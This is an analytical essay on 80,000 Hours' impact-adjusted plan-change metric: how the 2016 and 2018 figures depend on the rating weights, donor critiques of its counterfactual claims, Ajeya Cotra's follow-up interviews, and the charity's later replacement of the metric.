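When 80,000 Hours (2017) announced the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought it odd for the charity to criticise itself over something it had deliberately given up, like deciding that marathons are unimportant and then regretting not having run one. The charity replied that if it had thought more about its plans and metrics, it could have anticipated some of the problems and been more effective for several months. That seems right even without hindsight, because the 2016 review had already attributed the slow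 growth in 10s to the long delay, and the charity had already discussed the objection that a 10 was worth more than ten 1s.

### What a 10 was worth

In its appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours defended counting a career change rated 10 as ten times as valuable as one rated 1. It accepted that its recent growth would be less valuable than it looked if a 10 should count as 50, but it expected growth in the 10s to pick up after a delay.

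But 80,000 Hours had also guessed that the best 5% of changes accounted for about half of the total impact, which implied a wider gap between the best changes and the rest. According to counts published a year later, 1,806 people had changed plans by November 2016, and the top 5% of them accounted for only 37% of the points. For that group to account for half, each change scored 10 would have needed 17 or 18 points. Open Philanthropy, which investigated the charity for a grant at about that time, reported that its investigator would also have rated the 10s somewhat higher.

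In December 2017, 80,000 Hours added ratings of 100 and 1000 and reclassified its past cases. In an appendix to its review of 2018, it described a typical 100 as someone who moves into a promising position in one of its priority careers, in significant part because of the charity. Examples are a manager at an effective altruist nonprofit or a donor with a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year. A 10 was often someone with roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching such a position. Only one person was rated 1000.

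The charity also estimated the value of each kind of change in "donor dollars". One donor dollar is the value of a dollar given to the next best place the charity's donors would have funded.

| Rating | Estimated average value | Value relative to a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000 | 1 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 14 |
| 100 | $1.6 million | 229 |
| 1000 | $20 million | 2,857 |

According to the same review, 49 people had by the end of 2016 made changes that would have counted as 10s on the old scale. Seven of these changes now belonged in the new category of 100. At these values, the 49 changes were worth an average of $314,000 each, or about 45 times as much as a 1. The charity therefore came to believe something close to the objection that a 10 might be worth 50.

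The person rated 1000 accounted for 36% of the $55.8 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for all the plan changes in its history. All 1,500 changes rated 1 together accounted for 19%. The estimate for that one person was very uncertain, ranging from $700,000 to $60 million. The charity thought that a year earlier it would have estimated about $3 million for the same person, so new information about a single career had added $17 million.

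The evidence for the exact values is thin. The $7,000 comes from a random sample of ten people. For the most valuable changes, staff made their own estimates and usually asked at least two outsiders for theirs. They relied heavily on a survey in which about 30 leaders in effective altruism said how much money they would trade for additional staff. In its 2018 list of mistakes, the charity wrote that it should have been more sceptical of this survey, especially of its values for recent hires. It said it had given too little thought to the time senior staff spend hiring and managing new people.

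A reader on the Forum pointed out that jobs at the main effective altruist organisations are competitive. If 80,000 Hours had not influenced the successful candidate, the organisation would probably have hired someone else, so 80,000 Hours should claim only the difference in value between the two candidates. 80,000 Hours replied that these organisations were short of talent, and cited the survey as evidence that they valued an extra hire highly even after allowing for replacement. If the survey overstated the value of hires, that reply is weaker and the values for many top changes are too high. The claim that a few people account for much of the value is more believable than any particular ratio between the ratings.

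### Growth in 2016 on different weights

The new ratings greatly reduce the growth that the charity had reported for 2016:

| Calculation | 2015 | 2016 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 | 320.2 | 910.9 | 184% |
| December 2017, same weights | 263 | 922 | 251% |
| Appendix to the 2018 review, weights of 1, 10 and 100 | 614 | 1,084 | 77% |
| Same appendix, updated weights of 0.7, 10 and 150 | 771 | 888 | 15% |
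| Updated weights, recalculated from the published counts | 771 | about 1,037 | about 35% |

Besides their weights, the rows differ in the periods they cover and how they count changes. The first row compares all of 2015 with eleven months of 2016, while the second uses years that end in November. The two calculations in the appendix leave out the 0.1s, which the charity had stopped tracking, and subtract points for cases that staff later downgraded. The appendix also counts a change again when its rating rises, so a 10 from 2014 that became a 100 in 2015 adds 90 points to 2015.

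The updated weights, which include 2,000 for a change rated 1000, were the charity's best guess at the relative value of each category. They are almost exactly the values in donor dollars divided by 10,000. The total of 888 for 2016, however, does not match the counts in the same document:

| Changes recorded in 2016 | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | 653 × 0.7 | 457 |
| Rated 10 | 16 × 10 | 160 |
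| Rated 100 | 3 × 150 | 450 |
| Earlier 10s downgraded | 2 × −10 | −20 |
| Rated −10 | 1 × −10 | −10 |
| Total | | 1,037 |

With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the same counts give 1,083, one point away from the published 1,084. The published counts also give the 771 for 2015, after subtracting the 30 points that three upgraded cases already had. The mistake therefore seems to be in the 888. The gap is 149 points, almost exactly the weight of one change rated 100, so the charity may have left one out by accident. Including it raises the growth from 15% to about 35%.

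Neither percentage is a precise measure of progress, because both depend on a handful of people. The charity recorded four changes rated 100 in 2015, which made up about three-quarters of that year's points, and three in 2016. One more in 2016 would have added another 19 percentage points of growth. But the near-tripling reported in December 2016 clearly came from the changes rated 1, and it largely disappears if most of the value is in the highest-rated changes.

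With the updated weights, the fall of almost two-thirds in the cost per IASPC mostly disappears too. Dividing the charity's spending (£221,380 in 2015 and a projected £253,000 in 2016) by the updated points gives £287 in 2015 and £285 in 2016 (£244 with the recalculated total). The apparent rapid gain in efficiency depended mostly on how much more a change rated 10 counted than one rated 1.

Whether Open Philanthropy's forecasts for the following year came true also depends on how the changes are weighted. On 16 December 2016, it gave a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 impact-adjusted changes in 2017, and a 33% chance of at least 2,400. The total was 1,205 under the weights in use when Open Philanthropy made the forecasts, below both thresholds. With the new ratings, 80,000 Hours reported roughly 2,400.

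The best results of the 2016 work would have appeared only later, so none of this means that the work was worth little. The charity found that a change took an average of 1.2 years after the advice to reach a rating of 100, and sometimes more than three.

### The fall in 2018

In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) included a section on why IASPC had not grown. The total fell by 23%, from 2,211 to 1,713, or by 33% on the updated weights. The charity had aimed for 2,200 points on the simpler weights, twice what it expected to get if it cut back to one person doing the most basic work.

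The main reason was that nobody new received a rating of 1000. 80,000 Hours had put the chance of finding such a person at only 25–50%, and calculated that without the one from 2017 the total would have grown by 28%. The categories moved in different directions:

| Rating | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | 487 |
| 10 | 50 | 38 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |

The charity attributed the drop in 1s mainly to asking fewer people. It had removed several prominent survey requests from its website, and 3,909 people filled in an impact survey in 2018, down from 6,680 the year before. As in 2016, the total changed partly because the charity put a different amount of effort into finding plan changes.

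Staff had also become stricter about what deserved a 10. They estimated that this made the 2018 figure about 20% too low, which would explain most of the decline from 50 to 38. They considered the data too noisy to tell whether their advice had become less effective. The rise in 100s was encouraging, but the charity attributed it mainly to work from earlier years.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours also began to record negative plan changes, in which it thought it had caused someone to do less good or even do harm. It found five and gave no details, to protect the people's identities. It rated four of them −1 and the fifth, which it assigned to 2016, −10. Together they subtract 14 points from an all-time total of almost 6,000.

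That is probably an undercount, as the charity acknowledged. Its impact survey had not asked directly about ways it had made careers worse until that year, and people harmed by its advice may be less likely to answer its surveys. It later described one case from before 2019 in which an adviser had been too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person advised published work to advance their career and came to regret it because the work might contribute to dangerous technologies.

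## What outside readers and follow-up interviews found

80,000 Hours found most of these problems by rechecking its own records. Readers had raised some of them much earlier, in the comments on its December 2016 appeal to donors. They mainly questioned whether the charity had caused the career changes it counted. A researcher later tested this by interviewing some of the people whose changes the charity had rated most valuable.

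### A sceptical donor

The most detailed criticism came from a reader whom 80,000 Hours addressed as Michael, almost certainly Michael Dickens. After spending about 100 hours comparing charities, Dickens (2015) concluded in *My Cause Selection* that the strongest was Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which raises money from poker players. Michael also preferred REG, because he could easily see how its work led to donations. He thought the evidence for 80,000 Hours was very weak.

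Michael's main example was the claim that an average IASPC was worth £7,500 in donations. This assumes that people who took the Giving What We Can pledge would not have taken it anyway, that they would not have done something equally valuable instead, and that a pledge is worth as much as Giving What We Can estimated. Michael wrote that all of this had to be true for the charity to have the impact it claimed. That is a little too strict, since half the value remains if half of the people would have pledged anyway. But the errors multiply, so if each of the three assumptions holds only 75% of the time, 42% of the value is left.

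Ben Todd, who led 80,000 Hours, replied that staff asked people whether they would have pledged anyway and did not count those who said yes. He added that people seemed to decide about the pledge separately from their choice of job, so pledging did not keep them from a better career. The second answer is reasonable, but the first depends on the kind of self-report that Michael distrusted. Todd found Giving What We Can's estimate of a pledge's value persuasive and even thought it too low, because it ignored the chance of attracting an extremely large donor. Giving What We Can's later estimates are much lower.

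Michael also pointed out that 80,000 Hours counted a gain when someone left earning to give and took up direct work on a problem, and another when someone moved the other way. Both switches can be improvements, but only if each person moves to the work that suits them better. Todd answered that most people were leaving ordinary careers, and that staff would give a switch between two good options a lower rating or not count it.

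The survey answers in the appeal support Todd in terms of the number of people. Of those who had changed plans and answered the questions, 74% were not already involved in effective altruism and only 9% were heavily involved. But the people who made the highest-rated changes were often closer to the movement. A year later, 80,000 Hours wrote that it mainly coached people who already had some involvement. Of nine people who had recently taken jobs at effective altruist organisations, three were already fairly involved, and the charity had helped them by pointing out a suitable vacancy. They might well have found similar work without the charity.

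Another complaint was about marketing. The charity used pop-ups, frequent emails and repeated requests to sign up, and Michael argued that its metrics could show how many people this attracted but not how many it put off. Todd said he also worried about putting people off, but had seen no convincing evidence that it was happening. The site's bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave almost at once) was if anything better than usual, but it doesn't count people who read for ten minutes and leave with a worse opinion of effective altruism.

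80,000 Hours still had no good measure of this in 2019. That April, it removed the newsletter sign-up form from its home page, partly because it thought the form was hurting its reputation. New subscriptions fell by about 40%. In November, it found that people who had joined through the form opened its emails about as often as other subscribers. It restored the form but remained unsure how many visitors the form had annoyed.

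Michael also doubted that the charity could repeat its past successes. He thought it might not help start any more organisations, and that new articles would be worth less once it had covered the most important ideas. Todd replied that four new organisations, about one a year, was a good record, and that the charity encouraged people to start more. He thought articles could have increasing returns, since each new one made the site more impressive and drew visitors who might read the others.

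In 2017, 80,000 Hours published 48 new or updated pieces and its traffic rose by 80%, but the number of people reporting changes rated 0.1 or 1 from the career guide did not grow. 80,000 Hours had hoped that more of the new visitors would go on to its introductory pages. The specialist articles brought in promising people for one-to-one advice, so they were still worth writing, but they helped the rest of the site much less than Todd had suggested.

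These points reflected a disagreement about how much weak evidence should count against a charity. Todd was willing to accept weak evidence of a large benefit. He argued that donors who insisted on strong evidence would never fund work to fill important jobs, because its results are always hard to trace. He estimated a multiplier of about 4 for REG, after opportunity costs, and at least 15 for 80,000 Hours. The estimate for 80,000 Hours depends on the disputed value of a pledge.

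Dickens did not demand proof either. In 2015 he was willing to support far-future work with less evidence than GiveWell's charities had, as long as there were signs of competence, such as success at short-term goals. Todd's argument is a reason for donors to tolerate uncertainty, but it does not provide the better evidence Michael requested that the plan changes were doing good.

### Marginal costs and shared credit

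A reader named Rohin asked whether the charity had calculated its marginal cost by simply dividing the year's spending by the year's plan changes. This was evidently Rohin Shah, who had published an essay on the subject, *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, four days before the appeal. Shah (2016) argued that charities which promote effective altruism usually run many activities. They fund the best ones first, so an extra donation pays for something less effective than the average.

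Todd pointed to the charity's separate estimate of marginal cost, but advised against relying on it too much, because he expected more of the value of the 2017 work to come from long-term growth. He also argued in reply to the essay that a small organisation can become more efficient as it grows. Shah agreed that this could matter more than declining returns.

A reader who had helped run the workshops at Cambridge reported that they held about five events for 200 people each before the workshops stopped selling out. 80,000 Hours replied that it had been running out of participants at other universities until it learned to fill workshops through online advertising. The advertising reached more people who wanted to attend, but the charity had to pay for it.

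In 2017, 80,000 Hours' total costs slightly more than doubled while IASPC rose 31% on the original weights, so the cost per IASPC rose by more than half, roughly as Shah would have predicted. On the new weights, 80,000 Hours found that the cost per IASPC stayed flat. Neither comparison isolates the effect of extra donations, because some of the added spending went on higher salaries and the move to California.

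Shah also described how several charities can each be right about their own impact and still spend too much in total. For example, Alice might do an extra $2,000 worth of good after contact with five organisations that each spent $1,000 on her. If any one of them had been missing, she would not have changed. Each can therefore correctly claim to have turned $1,000 into $2,000, although together they spent $5,000.

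Todd accepted that credit can add up to more than 100%, but wanted a detailed case that this was a real problem, not just a possible one. The single-charity figure is still the right one for a donor who cannot affect what the other four organisations do. But it can mislead donors who fund several of the organisations, as many of the charity's likely supporters did. A survey of people who gave to such charities found that they expected to give about £4.5 million that year, while the Centre for Effective Altruism alone hoped to raise between £2.5 million and £5 million.

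Another reader asked whether people can reliably say what they would otherwise have done, and suspected that they would give the answer that seemed most acceptable. Todd agreed that the question was hard to answer. He said staff made a first estimate of the charity's share of the credit when they rated a change, and examined the most important cases in more depth. He argued that if most of the impact came from the top 5% of changes, understanding those would give a reasonable overall picture. He offered no data on how accurate the answers were, so his defence depended on how well staff had investigated the top cases.

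### How donors responded

The critics also found things to praise. Michael was glad that the charity had published a case for donating to it, which few organisations did, though he would have trusted an outsider's case more. Shah liked that it described individual plan changes, because the details show what kind of impact the totals represent. He also thought that most charities of this type were doing great work and should have more money.

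Some of the warmest support came from colleagues. In *CEA staff donation decisions 2016* (2016), 15 people at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, explained where they were giving. The Centre's chief executive, Will MacAskill, called the metrics of 80,000 Hours "very compelling", but he gave mostly to the Centre and advised larger donors to give the Centre twice as much as they gave 80,000 Hours. Only Max Dalton planned to donate to 80,000 Hours, and he intended to give it almost all of his donations. He thought each dollar it spent brought significantly more than a dollar's worth of money and talent to organisations working on the far future.

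80,000 Hours later announced in the comments that it had met its £1.7 million target. Its plans for the money included £670,000 to keep a year's costs in reserve and £350,000 for higher salaries over two years. Donors were therefore funding a larger and more secure organisation, and could do so without believing every figure for past impact.

### The follow-up interviews

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), ran the strongest outside test of those figures. She had commented on a draft of Shah's essay in 2016. After 80,000 Hours published its review of 2018, she contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in it and asked in more detail what would have happened without the charity. Some of them said it had played a significantly smaller role than it claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the charity's impact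 on the plan changes it tracked by a factor of two.

80,000 Hours then reviewed its earlier claims and concluded that it had been too optimistic about how easy it is to cause a "trajectory change", meaning a long-term change in someone's career direction that would not have happened otherwise. It called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It had been especially over-optimistic about people who already had ties to effective altruism, because others in the movement often help them to change careers. Michael's question about what people would have done instead therefore mattered most for the cases that the charity valued most highly.

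Five changes that staff had once rated 100 or more failed the new standard. The published counts suggest about 20 changes had received that rating by the end of 2018, so roughly a quarter failed. The charity was unsure how far to lower its estimates, but believed its new standard was similar to Cotra's.

The factor of two is a rough judgment. 80,000 Hours' account of the interviews includes neither the number of people Cotra spoke to nor how she chose them, and she also had to rely on what people said about their own past. But she was asking on behalf of a funder, and the same people gave the charity less credit once they had to describe in detail what they would have done otherwise. This is a serious problem for a system that relied on people's answers to simpler questions.

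### What the interviews imply for 2016

Cotra tested the 2018 evaluation, not the 2016 review. Some cases may appear in both, since about seven of the changes rated 100 date from 2016 or earlier. The charity did not identify the people she interviewed or the five changes that failed. The main reason to expect a similar error in 2016 is that staff used much the same method, starting from what people reported and then estimating the charity's share of the credit.

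The effect on the 2016 total depends on whether the overstatement is confined to the top cases:

| Changes that deserve only half their points | Total on the original weights | Total on the updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 922 | 1,037 |
| Those rated 10 or more | 827 | 732 |
| All | 461 | 519 |

Correcting only the top cases lowers the total by about 10% under the original weights, because most of the points came from changes rated 1. Under the updated weights, which count a change rated 1 as 0.7 points and a change rated 100 as 150, changes rated 10 or 100 contributed 610 points. Halving those removes 305 points, or about 29% of the total. Cotra's interviews give no direct evidence about the changes rated 1. The error for those changes could be larger, since staff investigated them less closely, or smaller, since most of the people who answered the 2016 questions were not active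 in the movement and had fewer contacts there who might have helped them change careers anyway.

If every change deserved half the credit, the historical cost of an IASPC would double from the charity's figure of £1,000, which it based on a total rounded up to £1.5 million, to £2,000. The growth rate would stay the same as long as the error was equally large each year. It would be wrong to halve every other estimate in the review as well. In the survey of large donors, for example, respondents credited 80,000 Hours with only 29% of their past gifts. More detailed questions might have lowered that share, but it already included part of the correction.

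The interviews do more to weaken Todd's argument that many debatable cases could together justify confidence. Cotra found the same kind of error in several of the cases the charity valued most, and adding more cases does not remove a shared error.

### The charity's verdict on IASPC

80,000 Hours found other faults in its system in 2019. Ratings were sometimes inconsistent because the standards were unclear. Staff had become stricter about giving a 10, so some of the 19 changes rated 10 in 2016 might not have earned that score two years later. The case studies often sounded more optimistic than the charity had intended, and staff had not investigated the top changes thoroughly enough.

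The charity had also made mistakes with "speed-ups", in which it brought forward something that would have happened anyway. It had not properly allowed for the skills and connections people would have gained in the meantime. The 2016 estimates for Animal Charity Evaluators and REG both depend on a speed-up, so they may have the same flaw.

80,000 Hours called its estimates of opportunity cost "conceptually confused" and thought they had probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was. It did not explain the confusion, but the 2016 documents contain a possible example. In them, the charity valued a year of a staff member's time at the £18,000 that person might have donated. In its appeal to donors, it valued a year of a graduate's work at £54,000, the average earnings of American graduates, to show how little it spent in comparison. At £54,000 a year, the 28 years of staff time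 would have cost £1.5 million instead of £504,000. The total cost before rounding would then be about £2.2 million instead of £1.2 million, or £1,470 per IASPC instead of £800.

The charity also admitted that it had put significant effort into IASPC even though many donors did not find the measure useful and it often did little to help staff set priorities. In 2016 the charity had used IASPC as the first argument in its appeal and as the basis of its target for the following year.

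80,000 Hours also decided that, by concentrating on plan changes, it had paid too little attention to its influence on the culture of effective altruism, which might matter more in the long run. Some of its outside advisers thought that parts of this influence were harmful. The charity also suspected that its communication had led people to focus too much on jobs at effective altruist organisations, which had few vacancies. Half of the changes it rated 10 in 2015 and 2016 had been moves into such jobs. The count of plan changes could not be used to measure this harm or the different one Michael had in mind.

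### What replaced it

In 2019 the charity spent about one full-time employee's year of work on two new systems. One rates a wide range of plan changes against set criteria. The charity wanted it to be quicker than the old ratings, easier for donors to understand, and more consistent between staff members. The charity had not fully implemented this system when it described it.

The other system looks more closely at the few changes that account for most of the expected value. Staff now ask what else influenced the person and what would have happened otherwise, and they require more evidence than the person's own statement that 80,000 Hours changed the course of their career.

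80,000 Hours expected the new systems to have problems too. Rating the top changes still took many judgment calls. Reports of the other changes still arrived late, and the charity did not know how well they predicted the number of top ones. It also believed it was missing a substantial part of its impact, and was unsure whether the work was a better use of time than other ways of evaluating itself.

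The charity also still depended on people answering its surveys. Newsletter subscribers are much more likely than others to report a plan change, so removing the sign-up form in 2019 may have made its evaluation less complete. In a later user survey, a coding error hid 14 key questions from a significant part of the audience, and staff had to write to them again.

Asking better questions about who caused a career change does not establish whether the new career does good. For years 80,000 Hours presented Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a positive example of earning to give. After FTX collapsed in November 2022 and prosecutors charged him, the charity removed most references to him from its site and changed how it checks the stories it publishes about its readers.
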